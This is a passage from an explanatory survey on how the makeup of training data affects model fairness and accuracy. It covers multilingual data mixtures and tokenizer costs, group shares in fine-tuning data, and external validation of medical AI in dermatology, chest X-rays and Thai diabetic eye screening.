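CLIP's filter slightly improved ImageNet accuracy but worsened all three results on landmarks and homes. The other filter was trained on multilingual data but nearly halved landmark accuracy, so multilingual training data does not guarantee that a filter selects more fairly. The same filter gave the best results on household objects, so one diversity test is not enough to show whether a filter is harmful.

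Pouget and colleagues also filtered their data for quality, discarding about 60% of it. The model trained on the translated global data still scored higher on Dollar Street than the one trained on English-only data (48.3% against 46.1%) and lower on ImageNet (66.3% against 67.0%). They trained only one model on each filtered dataset, so these small differences are less certain than their main results.

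In another experiment, Wang and colleagues increased the shares of seven languages that together made up 0.8% of their data: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu. They repeated examples until each language reached 1%, and left the other 93% of the training mix as before. They then tested how well the model matched photographs and captions in each language.

| Dataset | Seven rare languages | Other languages |
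|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs, original mix | 22.9% | 53.3% |
| 10 billion pairs, rare languages raised | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| 100 billion pairs, original mix | 25.0% | 54.6% |
| 100 billion pairs, rare languages raised | 29.9% | 54.3% |

For the rare languages, changing the mix helped more than collecting ten times as much data, and it lowered scores for the other languages by less than one point. Repeating data had failed in Pan and colleagues' experiment with bird pictures, but here the main problem may have been that the model had trained too little on the rare languages.

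The benefits were uneven. With the full dataset, accuracy at finding Swahili captions rose from 20.5% to 34.2%, while accuracy for Hindi stayed at 36.5%. Māori had made up only 0.001% of the data, so reaching 1% meant using each example about a thousand times as often. Even then, the model found the right photograph for a Māori caption less than 4% of the time. Raising a language's share did not improve accuracy on Dollar Street objects either, so photographs of poor people's homes are still needed.

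### When a group's share makes no difference

The experiments above changed many groups at once. To test the effect of a single group's share, Alloula and colleagues divided each of four datasets into pairs of groups, such as women and men. They fine-tuned models on 11 mixes of each pair, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the total amount of data the same. Three of the datasets contain images, and the fourth contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

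Leaving a group out of the fine-tuning data sometimes made no difference, as with the older X-ray patients. But a skin cancer detection model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. The table gives the average change in a model's accuracy on a group as that group's share of the fine-tuning data rises from 0% to 100%, estimated by fitting a straight line.

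| Task | Groups | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Women / men | 0.4 |
| | White / non-white patients | −0.3 |
| | Portable / fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Front / side view | 3.4 |
| Detecting malignant skin lesions | Women / men | 5.8 |
| | Lesions on the trunk / limbs | 8.2 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Posted before / after 2017 | 1.3 |
| | Sexual orientation mentioned / not mentioned | 9.4 |

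Sex made almost no difference for the X-rays but a substantial difference for the skin lesions, so a developer can't assume that an attribute that doesn't matter for one task won't matter for another. The skin-lesion figures are less reliable because the test had only 1,000 images.

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why some groups need their own data: the groups were scarce in pretraining, the model did badly on them from the start, or they contain an unusual proportion of positive cases. None consistently predicted the results across the datasets, although the last two did fit the results for the toxic comments.

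### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is about how a model represents each example internally, as a list of numbers from which its last layer calculates an answer. If the model represents two groups in much the same way, what it learns from one should apply to the other, but if it represents them differently, it needs examples of both.

In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the model's representations of red and green digits were almost as similar as those of two random groups. A model fine-tuned only on red digits did about as well on green ones. But the representations of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green ones, and accuracy on high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data contained none.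 Learning that 3 is odd does not help a model recognise that 7 is odd. In both comparisons, each group made up half of the original data and the model was equally accurate on both groups at the start, so neither scarcity nor initial difficulty can explain the result.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a developer retrains only the last layer on two different mixes. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the overall accuracies of the two resulting models, and *G*₁ and *G*₂ their accuracies on one group. Then

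|*G*₁ − *G*₂| ≤ 2ε + |*A*₁ − *A*₂|

Here ε is the largest total variation distance between the two groups' representations, comparing only examples with the same correct answer. (The accuracies give equal weight to the two answers.)

The last layer divides the possible representations into those it labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Among examples with the same correct answer, the fraction of a group that falls on either side is within ε of the fraction of everyone that does. Each model's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, which gives the 2ε when comparing two models. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.2 points, changing the mix can change the group's accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

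The bound can show that a group's share hardly matters, but not that it matters a lot, even when ε is large. It is also hard to apply exactly. Alloula and colleagues estimated ε by averaging the distances between groups on each number in the representation. Two groups can match on each number taken alone and still differ in how the numbers vary together, so the true ε may be larger than the estimate. With small samples, random variation can instead make the estimate too high.

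The estimated distances were still useful for prediction. In each of the three real datasets, groups with more distinct representations tended to depend more on their share of the fine-tuning data. This was also true when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch.

The researchers tested whether separation causes the dependence by penalising a chest X-ray model during pretraining for representing the groups differently. The estimated separation fell by about 13%, and the average effect of a group's share fell from 1.0 point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed information that the model needed for diagnosis, so this is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

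In a more practical test, Alloula and colleagues used two large medical models, each pretrained on more than a million images. They first measured the separation between groups and predicted that the type of scanner and the X-ray view would matter most. Balancing the fine-tuning data by these attributes raised accuracy on the affected groups by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or ethnicity helped little.

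### Why some missing data matters more

The experiments suggest that missing data matters most when a group's examples differ in ways the task depends on. Global data helped most with landmarks, where photographs of one, such as the CN Tower, cannot teach a model to name another, such as the Milad Tower. Many household objects look alike around the world, so the average gain for them was small, but the gap between rich and poor homes still narrowed. The way fluid around the lungs looks on an X-ray depends heavily on the angle of the X-ray but little on the patient's sex.

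This also means that more countries do not always make a better dataset. *Pretrain Where?* (2026) compared models pretrained on satellite images from the whole world with models pretrained on images from one continent. The European dataset gave the best results, both on global tests and on tests of individual continents, where it did better than data from the continent itself. Across ten pretraining datasets, performance was strongly related to variety in spectral values, the amounts of light recorded at different wavelengths, but only weakly related to variety in continents, climates and vegetation zones, or types of land cover. A satellite model learns from spectral values, and the geographic spread of its images is a poor guide to how much those values vary.

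The practical lesson for developers is to find out which differences affect the task before paying for more data. With a modest number of labelled examples from each group, a developer can measure how far apart the groups are in a pretrained model's representations. If the representations are nearly the same, the money may be better spent on more accurate labels or more data overall. Alloula and colleagues warn against using such a result as an excuse to neglect marginalised groups. They compared only white and non-white patients, so a small group within "non-white" could still need its own data.

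Their method also assumes a model that has already learned from both groups. In their main experiments, pretraining included a random sample of each dataset, so the model had already seen data from a group even when that group's share of the fine-tuning data was 0%. When they trained from scratch, loss changed about ten times as steeply with a group's share as when they retrained only the last layer. Fine-tuning results can therefore understate how much a group's data mattered in pretraining.

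The web-scale experiments have different limits. Even Wang and colleagues' largest model has only about 600 million parameters, and all of these models match images with text instead of generating answers. Larger models might learn more from rare examples, or might need fewer of them. Google has not released either version of WebLI, so outsiders can't repeat the two largest experiments on the same data. Because the web has few photographs of poor people's homes, none of these experiments shows how much the gap would shrink if someone took more.

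## Experiments that change the mix of languages

A language model uses the same parameters for every language, so adding a language to its training data can help or hurt its performance on the others. It can help through transfer. For example, a model that has learned Spanish needs less Portuguese text because the two languages share much of their grammar and vocabulary. Adding a language can also hurt through competition, since parameters that store Finnish word endings are not available for Portuguese ones. Conneau and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" in 2020 for cases where added languages make a model worse at each language it already had. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law covers transfer but not competition.

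### The ATLAS experiments

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used 774 training runs to measure both effects. The models ranged from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, though the comparisons between pairs of languages used models with 2 billion. The text came from MADLAD-400, a collection built from Common Crawl. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in English, 7.9 billion in Hindi and 770 million in Swahili. Some models learned one language, some two, and others up to 420. The researchers measured loss on new text in 48 languages, using a version of loss that can be compared across languages.

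They then fitted a scaling law for the loss on a chosen target language:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the loss that no model or dataset can remove. *D* is the effective amount of data, which adds up text from three sources:

*D* = *S*(target language) + Σ τᵢ *S*(language *i*) + τ₀ *S*(all other languages)

Each weight τ is the value of a token from elsewhere. If τ for Spanish were 0.2 when the target is Portuguese, five Spanish tokens would be worth one Portuguese token. The function *S* discounts repetition. Text counts in full the first time through, but if a language has only *U* different tokens and the model trains on *m* passes through them, they count as

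*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*m* − 1))) / λ]

A larger λ means that repeated text loses its value faster.

To test the law, the researchers predicted the loss for language mixes they had not used to fit it. They scored the predictions with *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The full law scored 0.82, while a version that pooled all the other languages instead of giving the main ones their own weights scored 0.66. So it matters which languages a developer adds, as well as how much text.

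### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mix of two languages. They then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs / tokens the monolingual model needs)

Suppose a Portuguese model reaches a given loss after 42 billion tokens, and a model trained on equal parts Spanish and Portuguese reaches it after 84 billion. Both have then trained on 42 billion tokens of Portuguese, so the Spanish neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If the bilingual model needed only 75.6 billion tokens, the score would be 0.2, and the Spanish would have reduced the Portuguese needed by 4.2 billion tokens.

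Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. A shared script predicted transfer best, followed by a shared language family. But languages interfered with each other on average even when they shared a script, with pairs averaging −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Larger models had less interference. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11), although close relatives such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally.

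The published table covers 38 languages in both directions, or 1,444 combinations, but the researchers directly measured at most 90 of them, all among ten widely used languages, including English, Chinese and Hindi. A statistical model estimated the rest from how fine-tuning on one language changed the loss on another. It explained 85% of the variation in pairs left out of its training, but those pairs came from the same ten languages. Urdu and Pashto have negative scores with every other language in the table. Those scores are estimates, and the two languages are unlike most of those the researchers tested, so a developer should check the scores before dropping either language from a mix.

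### How much a model has to grow

For the curse itself, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and fitted a second law:

loss = *L* + *A K*^φ / *N*^α + *B K*^ψ / *D*ₜ^β

*K* is the number of languages, *D*ₜ is the number of tokens in the target language, and *L* is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The exponent φ was 0.11, so training on more languages requires a larger model. The exponent ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when training includes more languages.

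A developer who multiplies the number of languages by *r* can keep every language's loss unchanged by multiplying the model size by *r*^(φ/α) and the total data by *r*^(1 + ψ/β). With the fitted values, four times as many languages require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text. The example below applies these formulas to a model with 2 billion parameters and ten languages.

| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Computation |
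|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 billion | 100 billion | 10.0 billion | 1 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion | 166 billion | 8.3 billion | 2.0 times |
| 40 | 2.8 billion | 274 billion | 6.9 billion | 3.8 times |

By this estimate, the curse is mild, and a developer can overcome it with more computation. But training on forty languages takes almost four times as much computation as training on ten, so the computation per language is only slightly lower. Transfer between languages roughly offsets the competition between them and does little more.

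The estimate also assumes that enough text exists. MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili, so a model that needs 6.9 billion would have to be trained on them nine times. This second law treats repeated text as if it were new.

### Where the experiments disagree

An earlier study, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), found much greater harm from adding languages. Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They kept the amount of target-language text fixed and added text from ten other languages, so any harm had to come from competition between languages rather than from lost data. They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect.

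For languages with a million tokens of their own, adding a billion tokens from similar languages helped about as much as having 22% more text in the original language, and the best additions helped as much as 33% more. For languages with a billion tokens of their own, the same addition did as much harm as removing 63% of their text, and in some cases as much as removing over 85%. The harm may be smaller in larger models, because the largest model tested had 45 million parameters and competition between languages for a model's capacity should be greatest in the smallest models.

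Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. They divided the non-English tokens among languages in two ways. In the natural mix, each language's share matched its share of the available text. The other mix used temperature sampling, which reduces the differences between those shares. At the setting they chose, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as many tokens.

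| Languages besides English | English loss, natural mix | English loss, flattened mix |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Loss for the larger non-English languages followed the same pattern, staying stable in the natural mix and rising by up to 0.1 in the flattened one. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to limited model capacity and the noisy text that comes with very small languages, not to the number of languages. Part of the rise also occurred because every token given to a small language came from a larger one. The rise was smaller when the researchers kept the amount of text in the larger languages constant.

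The stable loss in the natural mix is weaker evidence against the curse than it seems, because the last few hundred languages supply so little text that adding them barely changes the training data. The result shows that adding them doesn't harm the larger languages, but it doesn't show that the model learned the added languages well. In ATLAS, where every language got an equal share, the number of languages affected loss more than model size or the amount of text did. A developer who wants a model that works in all 400 languages is in a situation closer to the one in ATLAS.

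The studies' findings also differ on what makes one language useful to another. Similar grammar mattered most in Chang and colleagues' experiments, and shared vocabulary added little, whereas script mattered most in ATLAS. The difference may come from how the two teams divided text into tokens. Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own vocabulary, while the multilingual models in ATLAS used a single vocabulary of 64,000 tokens for all languages, which lets languages in the same script share pieces of words. Foroutan and colleagues tested Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the main language of the mix. English and Russian worked about equally well until the main language took up more than half of the data, when Russian became slightly better. Combining them gave the lowest loss.

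There is clearer evidence that a high percentage of English in the training data does not necessarily harm a model's performance in other languages. With 100 billion tokens in total, performance in other languages began to fall once English made up more than about 40% of the data. But when Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion non-English tokens and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the mix without harming the other languages. Developers should therefore look at how much text the other languages have, not just the percentage of English. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may be able to handle many more languages.

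### How a tokenizer divides text

These experiments count data in tokens, and a token holds much less text in some languages than in others. The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats how text is split into tokens as one of the main design choices that widen or narrow the gaps between languages.

Most current tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, build their vocabulary from a large sample of text in three steps.

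1. The program stores the sample as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, and a letter in most Indian scripts takes three.
2. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often and merges the two into a new unit.
3. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 units.

A tokenizer built from mostly English text stores common English words as single tokens, but may split a single letter of a rare script into several. The tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023 splits "Have a great day!" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. It splits a single word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, into nine tokens.

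The same thing happens with whole sentences. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* includes a short greeting in Gujarati in which the model introduces itself. The older tokenizer split it into 145 tokens. The English version has about 17 words, so it would take roughly two dozen tokens at one per word or punctuation mark.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts across languages using 2,000 sentences professionally translated into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the same content took 1.5 times as many tokens in Portuguese as in English, 3 times as many in Arabic and 15 times as many in Shan. Tokenizers can also reflect oddities in the text used to build them. GPT-2's tokenizer had a single token for the Japanese name of the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins but needed three for the everyday character meaning "say".

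### Current tokenizers

Newer tokenizers have removed much of this penalty for large languages. OpenAI's next tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5, cut the Gujarati greeting from 145 tokens to 33. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared nine tokenizers on Indian languages, using translated sentences from the collection Petrov and colleagues used. The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every token in the English version. Sarvam is an Indian developer.

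| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

An average sentence takes 26 tokens in English on the GPT-5 tokenizer, 131 in Odia and 358 in Santali, which got slightly worse when OpenAI changed tokenizers. The Sarvam figures show that the penalty is not a property of the languages. Mizo uses Latin letters but still needs 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer, so a familiar script does not solve the problem alone. (Arimbur and colleagues work for a company with its own competing tokenizer, but they tested only public ones and released their counts.)

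Developers usually charge by the token, and tokens also affect a model's speed and how much text it can handle. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot with 100,000 chats a month would cost about 57,000 rupees on GPT-4o in English and 284,000 in Odia. The choice of model can affect the cost even more. The Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees on Sarvam's larger model, though they did not compare the quality of the answers.

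*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English on the GPT-5 tokenizer and 2.5 times as many on the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4. These ratios are not comparable with the Indian ones because they are per word, and Amharic often uses one word where English uses several. If an Amharic translation had two-thirds as many words as the English, the ratio for the same content would be 4.9 instead of 7.4. The two tokenizers can still be compared with each other because the number of words cancels out, and the Amharic ratio is about two-thirds lower on Gemma 4's tokenizer than on GPT-5's.

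It is less clear that a wasteful tokenizer makes a model less accurate. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no correlation between the token penalty and GPT-4o's scores on three tests. Wolof had a low penalty and an average score of 37%, while Amharic had by far the highest penalty and scored 59%. But Amharic was the only language of the 15 with a penalty above 2.3, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of severe fragmentation. In a retraining experiment in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did much better in Spanish with a tokenizer built for Spanish, although a gap with English remained.

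Tokenizers also complicate the mixture experiments. Foroutan and colleagues used a tokenizer from the French company Mistral that needs about 13 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, according to Arimbur and colleagues. With equal numbers of tokens, Odia would have about a thirteenth as much content as English, and the model might appear to have no capacity left for Odia.

### Remedies for scarce text

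Repeating the text is the easiest remedy, but its benefit soon levels off. In ATLAS, returns fell visibly for Hindi and Swahili after many passes. If λ is 0.5, four passes through a text are worth 2.6 passes' worth of new text, nine are worth just under 3, and no number is worth more than 3. In the image–text experiments, repetition helped Swahili but did little for Māori.

This ceiling is low compared with what a small language needs. The ATLAS fit for Swahili has a β of 0.26, so halving the part of the loss that depends on data would take about 14 times as much text. For English, with a β of 0.41, it would take about five times as much. The Swahili fit is rough (it implies that a large enough model with enough data could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero), but a threefold gain from repetition would still fall well short.

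Adding text from other languages helps a little more. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the best additions helped as much as a third more text in the target language. A developer can also take an existing multilingual model and continue training it on the target language. Longpre and colleagues found that this beat training a new 2-billion-parameter model from scratch until the new model had trained on 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching even the lower figure in Swahili would take 187 passes through the Swahili text in MADLAD-400, so for languages with little text, it is nearly always better to start from a multilingual model.

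Machine translation and synthetic text could supply far more material, but none of these experiments tested them, so they can't be compared directly with repetition. The closest evidence comes from the experiments that translated image captions into English, and it is mixed. Translating from English into a small language is riskier because translation programs are weakest in languages with little text. A model that writes synthetic Swahili has the same weakness, and the next model would be trained on its mistakes. Translated English pages also keep their original subjects, as translated tests do, so they could improve a model's Swahili while teaching it little about Tanzania.

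**Collecting new text and speech** is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these remedies that reliably adds what speakers of a language know and how they use it. The mixture experiments did not measure its effect directly either. The ATLAS fit implies that doubling the amount of unique Swahili text would cut the data-dependent part of the loss by about 16% and double the maximum that repeating the text can add.

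### A coalition to collect language data

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation and 60 partners announced a joint effort to close these gaps. The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, and groups that already work on African and Indian languages, such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. According to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are now underrepresented to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

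So far the partners have announced plans but no results. Over the first year, they intend to build openly licensed language datasets, set up benchmarks to track progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent. The announcement gives no list of languages, no budget and no target for the amount of data. It defines success as AI working well enough for speakers "to accomplish what matters to them". Until the partners turn that into a score for each language, they could count people as served because a model accepts input in their language, even if its answers are poor.

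Open data would at least let researchers measure the effect of collecting new data. They could train matched models with and without a new Hausa dataset, then compare the gain with what they would get by spending the same money on repeating existing Hausa text or translating other text into Hausa.

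## Field studies in medicine and speech recognition

External validation tests a model on patients or speakers from places that supplied none of its training data. The usual test instead uses a held-back part of the developer's own dataset. External validation can be retrospective, using stored records, or prospective, with the system running in a clinic as patients arrive.

A benchmark such as ImageNet or BLEnD is a fixed set of examples for comparing many models. External validation tests whether one system works for one target population, ideally on the photographs or recordings people there make in their ordinary work. This gives a better idea of the consequences in practice, such as a missed cancer.

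When a system does poorly at a new hospital, the cause can be hard to identify because the hospital differs in many ways at once from those that supplied the training data. Its patients may have different skin tones and diseases, its staff may use other cameras, and its doctors may record diagnoses less accurately. Some studies narrow down the causes of a poor result by matching cases or by changing one thing at a time.

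### Where the patients come from

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) reviewed 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on US patients. Of these, 56 used patients from at least one identifiable state. California supplied patients for 22 of the 56, Massachusetts for 15 and New York for 14, while 34 states supplied none. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers' institute, 71% of the 56 studies used patients from at least one of those three states, and about 60% used patients from only those states.

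About a fifth of Americans live in the three states. Texas, with about 9% of the population, appeared in one study, and Florida appeared in none. But Kaushal and colleagues did not test any models, so their results don't show whether a model trained in Boston would work well in Miami.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a worldwide review published in March 2026, covers the participants in 171 studies of medical AI. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 28.7% took place in China and 18.9% in the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries accounted for 95.1%, and low-income countries for none. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence of whether the models work for patients in low-income countries such as Burundi.

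Even where studies exist, readers often cannot tell which groups they cover. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% did not report the ethnic make-up of their data.

### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Public collections of skin images consist mostly of light-skinned patients. To test how this affects diagnosis, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of photographs from Stanford's clinics, for *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). They classified patients on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight. The first version of DDI had 208 images of the two lightest types, 207 of the two darkest and 25 of the types between.

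The researchers paired each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin, matching the diagnosis and the patient's gender and age as closely as possible. A laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, so the labels did not depend on a doctor's reading of the photograph.

They then tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The table gives each model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, where guessing would give 0.50.

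| Model | Its own test images | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | DDI, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All three systems did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing. At a threshold based on its developers' data, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues note that dark-skinned patients in the United States already tend to be diagnosed later, so a tool like this could make that disparity worse.

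But skin tone explains only part of the fall. Even on light skin, the models scored 0.20 to 0.30 lower than on their own test images, which is more than the difference between light and dark skin. DDI contains only lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy, so even the benign ones tend to look suspicious. It also includes rare diseases that were scarce or absent in the models' training data, and leaving these out raised every model's overall score. The HAM 10000 model had the additional disadvantage of being trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while DDI consists of ordinary photographs.

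On common diseases alone, ModelDerm did about equally well on light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70), while the other two models still did worse on dark skin. ModelDerm's training data included both Asian and white patients, while the other models' data came mostly from white patients. This is consistent with varied data helping, but the models also differ in other ways, and the groups are small enough that chance could have affected the results.

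Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm with group DRO and two other methods meant to make a model work evenly across groups. None significantly narrowed the gap, and the researchers conclude that the problem lies in the data rather than the training method. But the training images had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers grouped them by source instead. The methods might have done better if the images had been grouped by skin tone.

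### What fine-tuning repaired

The final version of DDI has 656 images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), the same team fine-tuned models on some of these images, which closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin. The fine-tuned models were also better than dermatologists at identifying cancer on dark skin.

The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence than the original test, because the gap disappeared when the researchers changed the data. But fine-tuning on DDI exposed the models to more dark skin, more rare diseases and more photographs from Stanford's cameras at the same time, and any of these may have contributed. The fine-tuned models were also tested on images from the same collection, so their scores are no longer external validation, and a clinic in Nairobi, for example, would need to run its own test.

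The dermatologists in the study were also less accurate on dark skin. Because dermatologists often label the training data, collecting more photographs of dark skin may not be enough.

The cause may also be more specific than skin tone. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) regrouped the DDI images by the colour contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin. Models trained on a standard collection did worse on low-contrast images, and fine-tuning on the varied images also narrowed that gap. A dataset balanced by skin tone could still have too few low-contrast lesions.

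### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Compared with the hospitals that supplied the training data, a clinic in a poorer country may see more dark-skinned patients, more infections and eczema, and fewer suspected cancers. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of disease mix. They froze four image models, trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations, and scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight.

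DDI was used to measure the effect of skin tone because its diagnoses are similar across groups. Scores for the best and worst groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18, but the worst group was not always the darkest, and for a model trained on skin cancer images it was the lightest. A second US collection, SCIN, was used to measure the effect of disease because it consists mostly of conditions other than cancer. The cancer model's accuracy was 0.62 on the kinds of lesion it had trained on and 0.21 on SCIN's seven categories, where guessing would give 0.14.

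Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. But the two effects are hard to compare because the DDI test has two possible answers and the SCIN test has seven. Each skin-tone group also had only 55 to 77 test images, so the study could miss a consistent disadvantage for dark skin. The drop in performance on SCIN is clearer evidence that a model trained only on cancers works badly on other conditions, whatever the patient's skin tone.

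A larger study of real clinical cases supports the same conclusion. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area that had supplied none of its training data. The model's first three guesses included the right diagnosis for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Errors were associated with certain kinds of condition, but not with age, sex or skin type.

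Rikhye and colleagues then reweighted the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's training data. With the same model and photographs, accuracy rose to 84% on clinicians' photographs and 79% on patients', so much of the original shortfall came from the mix of conditions. Without the reweighting, retraining only the model's last layer with extra examples of rarer conditions raised accuracy to 86% and 84%, respectively.

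The result on skin type is much less certain. Only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a recorded skin type, about 4%, had one of the two darkest types, so the study could easily have missed a substantial disadvantage for them. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone images.

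Small samples are also a problem in tests of general-purpose models. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which GPT-4o detected 100% of melanomas on the lightest skin types and 43% on the darkest. The margins of error were 57–100% and 16–75%, which suggest samples of about five melanomas on the lightest skin and seven on the darkest.

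### Chest X-rays outside the United States

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists do not normally try to do. Some developers therefore try to remove racial information from diagnostic models, in case a model uses it as a shortcut. They develop and check these removal methods mostly on US data. *Lost in Translation* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the racial information is the same outside the US.

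Researchers trained separate models to predict sex, age and race on X-rays from US hospitals, then applied them to seven collections from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam. The models for sex and age worked well on most of these collections. The model for race had worked well across US hospitals, but its predictions abroad differed substantially from each country's racial make-up.

The foreign collections did not record patients' race, so Bachina and colleagues had to compare the predictions with census figures. This comparison is rough for Brazil and Spain, where one hospital's patients may not resemble the national population. It is more reliable for the four Asian countries, where over 99% of people would count as "Asian" in the US census. One plausible reason for the failure is that a US category such as "Asian" covers people of very different ancestry, and Asian patients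 in US hospitals do not have the same mix of ancestries as the population of Asia.

The study shows that a method for removing racial bias in Boston may remove the wrong information in Hanoi. It does not show that US-trained diagnostic models fail abroad, because none of these models diagnosed disease. The study also gives reason to be cautious about the controlled X-ray experiments, in which a patient's race or sex made little difference to accuracy, because groups defined in one country may not apply in another.

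### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of this blindness if they find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. Google therefore worked with the health ministry to install a model that checks photographs of the eye for signs of damage.

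*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had already tested such a model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test was large and used the right population, but it included only images good enough to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than clinics with limited resources could reliably produce. A test restricted to gradable images could not have revealed this, because it would have excluded the photographs that caused the problem.

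The domain shift here lay mainly in the conditions in which the photographs were taken, since the clinic patients came from the same country and had the same disease as the people in the earlier test. Collecting more good photographs of Thai eyes would therefore do little to help, but better cameras and rooms might, as might training on the kind of photographs these clinics take. Conditions and patients are not completely separate, however, because cataracts and small pupils can also spoil a photograph, and patients of poorly equipped clinics are more likely to go without a result.

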